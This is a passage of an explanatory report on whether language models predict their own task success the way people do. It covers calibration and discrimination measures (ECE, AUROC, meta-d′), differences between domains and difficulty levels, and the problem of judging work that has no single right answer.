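# Do language models predict their own success the way people do? Domain, difficulty and skill patterns in model self-assessment

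## What it means for a model to predict its own success

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text piece by piece, having learned from a vast body of writing which piece is likely to come next. A user can ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task before it tries. The answer is a forecast, which can be scored against the result as a weather forecast can. Psychologists have long studied such forecasts in people as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Researchers now use the term for language models too, but *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed meaning for it. Some researchers apply it to confidence ratings, and others to a model revising its own draft. This report deals only with forecasts of success and how good they are.

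*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. The researchers showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. Separately, they gave the model the same task to solve and checked its code. A single forecast and result reveal little about how well a model predicts its success, because even with accurate forecasts, tasks rated at 80% should end in failure one time in five. Across all the tasks, however, every model's average forecast was higher than its actual success rate. Most models also tended to give higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve.

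This report compares models with people on three patterns from research on human self-assessment. People tend to judge their own performance better when a task has a checkable result than when quality is a matter of opinion. They tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. People who perform worst also tend to overrate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Whether models show any of these patterns depends a good deal on what one measures.

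### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model attempts $N$ tasks. Write $p_i$ for its stated confidence on task $i$ (the probability of being right that it gives when asked) and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of successes:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i$$

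A negative value means underconfidence.

Calibration is a stricter demand. Stated probabilities should match success rates at every level, so that tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time and tasks rated 30% succeed 30% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the forecasts into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

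$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in band $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ their success rate and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. The formula in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) uses ten bands, while other work has used eleven.

Neither measure captures whether the model can sort the tasks it will solve from the ones it won't. That is discrimination, and the standard measure is AUROC. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the chance that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

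$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a higher confidence score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. The curve plots the share of successes above a confidence cut-off against the share of failures above it, for every possible cut-off. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size.

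Suppose Model A attempts ten tasks, gives itself an 80% chance of success on each, and solves eight. Its overconfidence is 0. Its ECE is also 0, because all its forecasts fall in one band, where confidence equals the success rate. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because all 16 pairings of a success with a failure are ties, so the forecasts can't help a user find the two bad programs.

Model B also solves eight of the ten tasks. It assigns a 40% chance of success to each task it solves and 30% to each of the two it fails.

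| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on the eight solved tasks | 80% | 40% |
| Confidence on the two failed tasks | 80% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | −0.42 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

B is badly calibrated but ranks the tasks perfectly. Its ECE exceeds its underconfidence because its forecasts are too low on the solved tasks and too high on the failed ones, and those errors partly cancel in a plain average. They also cancel within a band, so ECE depends on the choice of bands. With all ten forecasts in one band, B's ECE drops to 0.42. A forecaster can also rank perfectly and be overconfident. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence whenever right and 99% whenever wrong.

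B's fault is easier to repair than A's. Anyone with a record of B's past results can read its 40% as "will succeed" and its 30% as "will fail". No such relabelling helps with A. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to A's. When the model GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code changes and estimated whether they worked, its ECE was 0.42. A standard rescaling of its estimates, fitted to the known outcomes, cut the ECE to 0.01. But a rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order cannot raise the AUROC, which was 0.58, not far above guessing.

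Now suppose A and B are the same model in two domains, coding for A and history for B. By overconfidence and ECE, its self-assessment is much better in coding. By AUROC, it is much better in history, where its forecasts separate successes from failures perfectly, while its coding forecasts don't separate them at all. The claim that a model "knows itself better" in one domain therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the measure, and the right measure depends on the use. A manager estimating how many of a thousand bug reports a model will resolve needs forecasts that are right on average, while one deciding which fixes a person should check needs forecasts that rank the fixes by how likely they are to be correct.

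Psychology makes the same distinction under other names. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares the measures used for people and for models, and calls discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers measure it in people with the correlation between confidence and correctness, with AUROC, or with a statistic called meta-d′ (explained below). ECE comes from computer science, but both fields compare confidence with success rate at each level of confidence. In the paper's illustration, the older model GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was still overconfident.

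They also caution that, in people, what looks like miscalibration can be a sensible strategy when some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone who suffers badly for confident errors may do well to lower every estimate. The warning in Barkan and colleagues' prompt could lower a model's estimates in the same way, which makes the overconfidence they found harder to dismiss as a product of the wording.

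### Ways of obtaining a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model that has a chat interface. But models tend to give round figures. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fall on three values. The resulting ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. Extracting the number from the reply can also fail. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. The extraction program often found no number in the replies of one model, GPT-oss-120B, and filled in 50 on 980 questions. The first version of the study reported an AUROC of .530 for this model and treated it as a distinct kind of failure, but the AUROC on the 518 usable answers is .800.

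A second method skips the question. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and researchers with access can read that distribution directly. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in answer B. For a free answer of $L$ tokens, Cacioli takes the average log-probability,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

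where each term is the log-probability of a token given those before it. This varies smoothly, with no pile-up on round numbers, but it reflects fluency as well as correctness, so an oddly phrased right answer may score low. A variant called P(true) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the word "true". According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities have tended to track correctness from answer to answer more closely than stated numbers do. If so, a poor stated number need not mean that the model holds no better information.

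Agreement between repeated answers is a third source. Researchers ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the answers match. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people's sense of certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers that occur to them. Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time. It is also hard to count for tasks such as writing essays or programs, where very different answers can be acceptable.

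Finally, researchers can observe which tasks a model declines when given the choice. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for a correct program, cost $1 for an incorrect one and could be declined for free. At those stakes, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The models' decisions quite consistently followed a cut-off in their stated confidence, which is some evidence that the stated numbers reflect estimates the models act on. But the cut-offs implied aversion to risk. A refusal can therefore reflect caution about losses as well as a low estimate of success, and researchers can't infer the estimate without accounting for the caution.

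These methods need not agree. Twenty of the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas had also taken a separate test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. Across the twenty, discrimination on that test did not correlate with discrimination by stated confidence (rank correlation of .00). Three Gemma 3 models from Google passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence had AUROCs of only .498 to .565. The two tests used different questions, which may account for part of the mismatch. Still, a finding about a model's confidence applies at most to the method and tasks used to measure it.

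### In-advance and after-the-fact estimates

Timing matters as well. An in-advance prediction rests on the task alone. After-the-fact confidence comes once there is an answer to inspect. The two call for different judgements, one about how the model fares with tasks of this sort and the other about whether this particular program works. More information ought to help the later estimate, but a finished answer can also look convincing and be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues describe a software repair with an estimate of 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% once the fix was complete. The fix failed. (In their set-up the estimates came from a separate run of the same underlying model, not from the run that wrote the code.)

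A model that reasons at length before replying can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and then report on the solution, so what looks like a prediction is really a judgment made afterward. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero in their single-step experiments. This prevents the model from solving the task first, but it also means that those models were tested without the reasoning they would normally use on hard problems.

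### Why errors and accuracy have to be counted

AUROC compares successes with failures, so it needs enough of both. If model B had forecast 50% instead of 30% for one of its two failed tasks, that failure would outrank all eight successes. Half of the 16 pairs would then be in the wrong order, and this single change would lower AUROC from 1 to 0.5, the level expected from chance.

Studies often have too few errors to estimate AUROC precisely, because good models make few mistakes on standard tests. Cacioli split the questions into six subject areas and tested 33 models, which gives 198 AUROC values. The median value is based on 20 errors, and 28 values are based on fewer than ten. For 36% of the values, the 95% confidence interval is wider than 0.25, which is half the distance from guessing to perfection. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026),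 one model answered every question correctly with an average confidence of 0.786. It was underconfident by 0.214, but its AUROC is undefined because it made no errors to compare with its correct answers. Having too few successes also makes AUROC imprecise. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 of the 100 difficult software tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, and its in-advance AUROC was 0.62, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

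Another reason to report accuracy beside each of these measures is that it affects them. Overconfidence, for example, is average confidence minus accuracy, so a model that always gives 80% is underconfident by 0.15 on a test where it gets 95% right and overconfident by 0.40 on one where it gets 40% right. This looks just like the hard-easy effect, even though the model's confidence is the same on both tests.

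AUROC also depends on accuracy, though less obviously. When a task is easy for a model, its few errors tend to come from borderline cases, which are easy to flag with low confidence. Steyvers and Peters raise this objection to a comparison that found people and models about equally good at discrimination, because it did not adjust for how well each did on the task. Psychologists correct for task performance with meta-d′. In a two-choice task, d′ measures how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the share of the available information that reached the ratings, where 1 means all of it.

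The correction can reverse a conclusion. Servajean and Servajean gave three models three two-choice tasks, such as telling positive from negative sentences, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination. AUROC largely tracked d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral-Medium-2508 judging whether a sentence was spoken or written, yet Mistral's ratings used more of the information available to it. The method suits two-choice tasks, but Cacioli argues that it fails for open questions, where the model never makes a two-way decision.

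When meta-d′ is unsuitable, researchers can compare answers item by item. AUROC rose from .565 to .771 between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from .708 to .798 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Cacioli examined the questions that each older model got wrong with a confidence of 70 or more. Gemma 4 answered 82.6% of them correctly, and its confidence hardly changed on the rest. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35%, but its confidence fell by an average of 7.9 points on those it still got wrong. Gemma's AUROC rose mostly because the newer model made fewer mistakes, while Opus's rose at least partly because the newer model was less confident in the mistakes that remained.

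## Mathematics, coding, facts and professional knowledge compared

People have only moderate insight into their own abilities. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined earlier meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own skills with their performance. These covered more than 330,000 people in total, according to Iowa State University (2014), Krizan's employer. The average correlation between self-rating and performance was .29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Individual meta-analyses found correlations from .09 to .63.

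To get a feel for .29, pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating also performs better. If ratings and performance jointly follow a bell curve with correlation $r$, the chance of winning the bet is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which comes to about 59% for .29. The lowest of the meta-analyses gives 53% and the highest 72%. Ten years earlier, the psychologists David Dunning, Chip Heath and Jerry Suls had reached a similar verdict in *Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004). They called the correlation "moderate to meager" in many domains, and noted that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than the person does.

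Zell and Krizan found that people's self-ratings matched their performance more closely when they rated a specific skill rather than a broad one, when performance was measured objectively, and when the task was familiar or simple. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, people judged their language competence most accurately and their nonverbal skills least accurately, with academic and vocational skills in between. Zell and Krizan attributed this to feedback. Someone speaking a foreign language soon finds out whether others understand, but people are seldom told how well they read facial expressions.

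If models are like people in this respect, they should judge themselves better in mathematics and coding than in most other domains, because a sum has one right answer and a program either passes its tests or fails. But people also judge themselves better on simple tasks, and a proof or a program can take many steps, so models might instead judge themselves worse in these domains. The studies of people and of models also measure different things. Zell and Krizan's correlations show whether people who think they are good at languages, for example, do better than people who don't. Most studies of models test whether a single model is more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Self-assessment in the same domain could be accurate on one of these measures and inaccurate on the other.

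Early work found that language models could usefully evaluate their own answers in several domains, but it didn't rank the domains. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used the P(true) method, which asks a model for the probability that its own answer is true. The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, school-level word problems with written solutions, short Python programs, and passages with the last word missing. In almost all cases, larger models evaluated themselves better. For models with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answers with a P(true) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Models also judged an answer better after seeing many of their own attempts at the same question.

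Kadavath and colleagues summarised these results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Brier scores are hard to compare across domains because they depend on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model gives every task in a domain the same probability, equal to its actual success rate in that domain. Its Brier score is 0.25 where it succeeds half the time and 0.09 where it succeeds nine times in ten. The lower score reflects only the higher success rate, because the model's estimates don't distinguish between tasks in either domain.

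### Thirty-three models on one exam

Cacioli's Metacognitive Profile Atlas compares subjects across far more models. Its questions come from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Cacioli drew 250 questions from each of the six subject groups. The average AUROCs over the 33 models were:

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models that did best here | Models that did worst here |
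| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied and professional | .750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | .703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | .697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | .688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | .662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | .655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied group includes law, medicine and accounting. The formal group includes mathematics. So the order is roughly the reverse of the prediction that models know themselves best in mathematics. (The atlas has no programming tasks, so it can't test the prediction for coding.)

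This does not contradict the human finding. Every question in the atlas has one correct answer out of four, so a law question is as objective as an algebra question. The groups may still differ in complexity, and people tend to judge themselves less accurately on more complex tasks.

The top and bottom of the order are fairly secure, but the middle is much less clear. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied group came first every time, formal reasoning landed in the bottom two in 93% of the redraws, and natural science did so in 92%. With 15 pairs of groups to compare, some differences will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the applied group beat only formal reasoning, natural science, the social group and the humanities. Factual recall did not differ reliably from any other group.

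Differences in question difficulty don't explain the order in any simple way either. Models were least accurate on the applied group (.828 on average) and most accurate on the humanities (.922). Within models, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across groups, with a correlation of .01. Cacioli points out that the choice of questions could still matter.

Many of the atlas's AUROC values rest on few errors, so Cacioli repeated the comparison using only values with a 95% interval no wider than .25. Formal reasoning fell from .655 to .586, while the applied group stayed at about .75. This larger gap may apply only to the weaker models that remained, because the excluded values came mostly from accurate models, which make few errors.

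The prompt is a more serious problem for mathematics than for the other subjects. It called for a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, with no instruction to reason first. A model that doesn't reason by default therefore has to answer before doing the calculation, and its confidence is in something close to a guess. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, had an AUROC of .843 on the applied group and .745 on formal reasoning. The applied value is again higher, but R1 made only 13 errors in the formal group, and the interval for the formal value (.596 to .875) includes the applied value.

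The groups also don't correspond closely to separate domains of self-knowledge. If natural science were one such domain, a model whose confidence works well in physics should tend to do well in chemistry too. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike in this respect than subjects in different groups (an average correlation of .173 in both cases). When Cacioli ranked 47 subjects by AUROC, the sciences were close to the applied subjects, with average ranks of 21.1 and 19.6, while the formal subjects averaged 28.8. The difference between the applied subjects and the other two groups combined was not statistically significant.

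Some models have large gaps between groups. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of .818 on the applied group and .539 on formal reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had .889 on the applied group but .485, no better than guessing, on natural science. Cacioli warns against using such profiles to decide when to trust a model. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the pattern over the six groups in one half barely predicted the pattern in the other (a median correlation of .157). Profiles can also change between runs. When GLM-5 was given the same 598 questions three months later, 98.5% of its answers had the same result, right or wrong, but its AUROC on formal reasoning rose from .609 to .757. Those two scores were based on three errors in the first run and five in the second.

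These results come from the atlas's second version, which corrects the error over GPT-oss-120B's missing confidence values. Cacioli also withdrew two claims. The claim that DeepSeek-R1's judgments ran backwards on the separate keep-or-withdraw test came from a scoring mistake, and the inference that training methods matter more than size relied on the faulty GPT-oss-120B values. The order of the six groups stayed the same.

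### Recall and reasoning

Cacioli has a tentative explanation for the order. A question about law or medicine often depends on a specific piece of knowledge, and whether the model has it may leave a clear internal trace. A calculation can go through a series of plausible steps and still reach a wrong answer. The atlas does not test this idea, but if the explanation is right, the important division is between recall and reasoning rather than between subjects.

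In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined this division directly by giving 12 models 38 tasks from eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Ratings of confidence, effort, ability and understanding were useful for predicting success, with the effort scale reversed so that low effort counted as a prediction of success. Ratings of how pleasant the task was, or how it related to the model's self-esteem, predicted little.

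When they sorted the tasks by subject, they found no clear pattern in which rating worked best. They then sorted the tasks by the type of knowledge or reasoning involved. Three other language models voted on the labels, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of .57, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). This table gives AUROC for some of the categories, calculated from the pooled answers of all 12 models. The first three rows group the tasks by type of knowledge, and the rest group the same tasks by type of reasoning.

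| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | .825 | .683 | .856 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | .681 | .769 | .769 (effort) |
| Conceptual knowledge | .642 | .698 | .698 (effort) |
| Deductive reasoning | .665 | .723 | .723 (effort) |
| Common-sense reasoning | .592 | .643 | .643 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | .592 | .624 | .624 (effort) |
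| Causal reasoning | .587 | .540 | .600 (understanding) |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers far better on factual tasks than on mathematical ones, where it did no better than on common-sense questions. The mathematical group contains two program-writing tasks as well as hard mathematics and science questions, so it covers many of the areas where the human finding would lead us to expect better self-assessment.

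The size of the gap is misleading, however. When several tasks share a pool, a model can get a high AUROC by telling easy tasks from hard ones. The factual group has four tasks: two about the periodic table, one about spotting anachronisms and one about hallucination (making up facts). A model that gives high ratings on chemical elements and low ratings on the hallucination test could score well even if its ratings didn't separate right from wrong answers within each task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data support this concern, because ratings discriminated better in domains where a model's accuracy varied more from task to task, with correlations of around .5 for confidence, effort and ability.

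The researchers avoided the problem in a further analysis. They calculated a separate AUROC for each model on each task, using whichever rating worked best there, and then estimated the effect of task type after allowing for the model's accuracy and its general level. AUROC was .085 higher for factual tasks than for conceptual ones, about half the gap in the pooled table. It was .134 higher for pure retrieval tasks, which involve little or no reasoning, than for common-sense tasks. For mathematical tasks it was only .004 higher than for common-sense tasks, a difference well within chance. Recall therefore keeps an advantage, though a smaller one, and mathematics still shows none.

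Coding may be a partial exception. The researchers also grouped the tasks another way, putting the two program-writing tasks with text simplification as tasks that require creating something. Failures were more predictable in this group than in analysis tasks, by a statistically significant .069, but three tasks are weak evidence, and one of them isn't coding. The researchers also counted pass rates as successes or failures using a cut-off of 0.5, so a program could count as a success while failing some of its tests. The result therefore doesn't measure how well models predict whether a program will work completely.

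Effort predicts success better than confidence on reasoning tasks partly because models overuse the top of the confidence scale. They rated their confidence 10 out of 10 in 37.3% of cases, whereas only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the end of the scale that predicts success. The resulting ties limit how well confidence can distinguish successes from failures. Models also report more effort on tasks that need slow, deliberate work, where a chain of steps has more chances to go wrong. In recall tasks, a wrong date can come to mind as easily as a right one, so effort carries little information about success, and ratings of ability or confidence work better.

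This division has exceptions, however. In the breakdown by subject, confidence was most often the best single predictor for the harder tasks in coding, mathematics and multilingual reasoning, even though coding and mathematics involve many steps. Effort may also reveal more about the task than about the model, since the 12 models largely agreed on which tasks took the most effort. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their rankings of the standard tasks was .83 for effort and .57 for confidence.

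The researchers tested this by having an outside model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each question would be for a language model. They then measured how much each self-rating improved a statistical prediction of success, using McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0.2 counts as excellent. On the standard tasks, the effort rating added 0.097 when the prediction otherwise used only question length, but 0.008 when it used Claude's difficulty rating instead. The confidence rating added 0.061 and 0.010, respectively. Claude's difficulty ratings therefore captured most of the useful information in these self-ratings.

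### Acting on confidence

A model may have a good sense of what it knows but be bad at expressing it as a number. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore tests self-knowledge with a game that needs no ratings. The model first answers a set of hard questions in an ordinary test. In the game, it either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, whose record on similar questions it has seen, with the aim of getting as many correct answers as possible for the team. A model with good self-knowledge should answer the questions it got right in the test and pass on the ones it got wrong.

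At first, the results seemed to favour reasoning over facts. Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, covers 11 models. Eight of them chose well enough to improve their accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman found this surprising, since people seem to feel at once whether they know a fact but often have to start on a problem before they know whether they can solve it. (That is an impression from introspection, and Ackerman didn't test any people.)

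But GPQA is multiple-choice, while on SimpleQA the model answers in its own words. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, Ackerman made a multiple-choice version of the factual questions and a short-answer version of the science questions. Much of the gap came from the format. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given options, and models did much worse on the science questions without them.

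Some of this has little to do with self-knowledge. Models often gave a different answer in the game from the one they had given in the test. An unsure model that guesses among four options will be right at least a quarter of the time, but a guess at a name or a date is almost always wrong. Some models also handed over too many or too few questions, which hurts the team's score even if they sort the questions well. Models tended to keep too many reasoning questions, especially in the short-answer format. By that standard they were more overconfident about reasoning, whether or not they were any worse at telling which questions they could answer.

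The later paper covers 17 models (counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two) and uses a measure that depends less on these accidents. Ackerman correlated each decision to answer or delegate with the result on the earlier test, after controlling for the question's topic, length and other surface features. The correlations did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = .32). This comparison is unusually clean because the models were equally accurate on both kinds of question in the multiple-choice sets, at about 48%. However, all the correlations were weak, with a maximum of .3. If models have so little usable self-knowledge, any difference between domains can only be small.

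Whether a model answers a question correctly on a single test may be a poor measure of its confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of probability over the answer options. By this measure, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option is more confident than one that divides it among four. The correlation between this spread and the decision to delegate reached almost .5 for the best model. The results for factual and reasoning questions again did not differ significantly (P = .59).

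In a second game, the model was told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not shown that answer, and had to give a different one. To do this reliably, it had to predict what it would have said. Several models managed it to a limited degree, again with no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = .09).

The advantage for recall in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data may differ from Ackerman's result because it comes from cues in the question. A model may have learned that it does well on chemical elements and badly on obscure people, and rate itself accordingly. Ackerman's analysis removes the effect of topic, so it would remove much of that advantage. The timing also differs, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models rated answers they had already given, while Ackerman's had to decide whether to answer at all. Nobody has run both methods on the same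 questions, so this remains a guess.

Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted whether a model would delegate were misleading cues to its accuracy. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those in the test. Delegating also had little practical benefit. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

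### Skill and answer keys

Ackerman's factual and reasoning questions happened to be equally hard for the models, but models are usually better in some domains than in others. Because AUROC tends to rise with skill, a difference in AUROC between domains may partly reflect a difference in skill. Servajean and Servajean show how large this effect can be using three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, telling speech from writing, and detecting whether someone has deleted a "the". The table shows AUROC beside the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which corrects for skill.

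| Model and measure | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, AUROC | .874 | .726 | .772 |
| GPT-5, meta-d′/d′ | .86 | .87 | .83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC | .805 | .629 | .565 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, meta-d′/d′ | .69 | .65 | .71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, AUROC | .852 | .668 | .546 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, meta-d′/d′ | .90 | .77 | .69 |

DeepSeek's ratio hardly changes between tasks, and the differences are not significant for DeepSeek or GPT-5. Measured by AUROC, DeepSeek's self-knowledge is good for sentiment and close to useless for missing words. This is because DeepSeek was much worse at finding missing words, which left it less information on which to base its confidence. Mistral's ratio is clearly higher for sentiment than for the other two tasks, so the kind of task affects its self-knowledge even after correcting for task performance.

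Skill probably can't explain the atlas results in any simple way, because the models there were least accurate on the applied group, where their confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. If lower skill had reduced AUROC as it did for DeepSeek, the applied group should have had a low AUROC. But accuracy on four-option questions is only a rough stand-in for d′, and the atlas has no equivalent correction.

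All these studies mark answers against a key, so they compare verifiable domains with one another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found failures slightly less predictable on subjective tasks than on objective ones, by .027 in AUROC. But their subjective tasks include recognising emotions, moral reasoning and judging what a character in a story will do next, and the researchers acknowledge that the vast majority of their tasks have well-defined correct answers. They leave long-form writing, conversation and creative work for later research. The human finding that prompted the comparison concerned objective versus subjective measures of performance. Testing it on models would require asking them to predict how good an essay or a piece of advice will be, and then having people judge the result.

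## Tasks without a single right answer

A model can predict whether its essay will succeed only after someone defines success. Researchers can judge a program by whether it passes its tests, and a forecast of a sports result or an award once the outcome is known. They have no such check for an essay, a design, a piece of advice or a research plan, so they have to ask people whether it is good, and the way they ask affects what the model is predicting.

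### Scores, preferences and acceptance

Judges can score the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each level. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric for Estonia's school essay exams, which has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points. A model could forecast its total out of 27 before writing. Over many essays, the average forecast minus the average score would show whether the model overrates its work, and the correlation between forecasts and scores would show whether it expects higher scores for the essays that get them.

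Judges can also compare two pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and counts an AI's work as a success if human evaluators find it at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate up to then. A forecast for one of these projects is a probability of success, so calibration and AUROC apply directly.

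An employer usually wants to know whether the work is good enough to accept. The research group Epoch AI tests models by this standard on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks. In a November round, none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A forecast of 65% from the best October models would therefore have been right about the rubric but far too high for acceptance, so a question that asks a model to predict its success has to name the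 standard.

Researchers also have to specify whose verdict counts. Suppose seven out of ten people prefer a model's essay to a rival's. A forecast of 70% matches the vote, but if researchers record only the majority verdict, the result is a win. If they score the forecast against the individual votes, 70% is the best possible forecast, but its Brier score is still 0.21. For a sum that the model is certain to get right, the best possible score is 0.

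### How disagreement hides self-knowledge

Judges disagree even when they have a detailed rubric. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two experts mark each essay independently, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. That happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024, according to Karjus and colleagues. Students appealed 96 marks in 2024, and 60% of the appeals raised the score. (Students presumably appeal when a mark looks too low, so these essays aren't typical.)

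This matters for self-assessment because a forecast can only be as accurate as the score it is compared with. Treat each score as the essay's true quality plus random error by the judge. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the forecasts, they don't change how forecasts and scores vary together, but they do spread the scores out. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

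$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

With a true correlation of .60 and a reliability of .50, researchers would observe a correlation of about .42 (.60 × √.50). This assumes that the self-rating is free of error. If its reliability is only .80, the observed correlation falls to about .38 (.60 × √.50 × √.80).

Someone who judged their essays and their algebra equally well would therefore appear to judge their algebra more accurately. This could partly explain why Zell and Krizan found that people's self-ratings fit objective measures of performance more closely than subjective ones. If the true correlation were .40 in both cases, the observed correlation would be .38 for a test with a reliability of .90 and .28 for a single judge with a reliability of .50.

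AUROC, the usual measure for models, shrinks in a similar way. Suppose half of a model's essays deserve to pass, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the model's confidence. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If the judge is wrong one time in five, a true AUROC of .80 is measured as .68, and even a perfect ranking can't score above .80. Wrong verdicts also distort measured overconfidence. If 90% of the essays deserve to pass, this judge will pass only 74%, so a model that correctly predicts 90% looks overconfident by 16 points. If 10% deserve to pass, the judge will pass 26%, so a model that correctly predicts 10% looks underconfident by 16 points.

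Using more judges helps. If one judge has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $k$ equally good and independent judges has a reliability of

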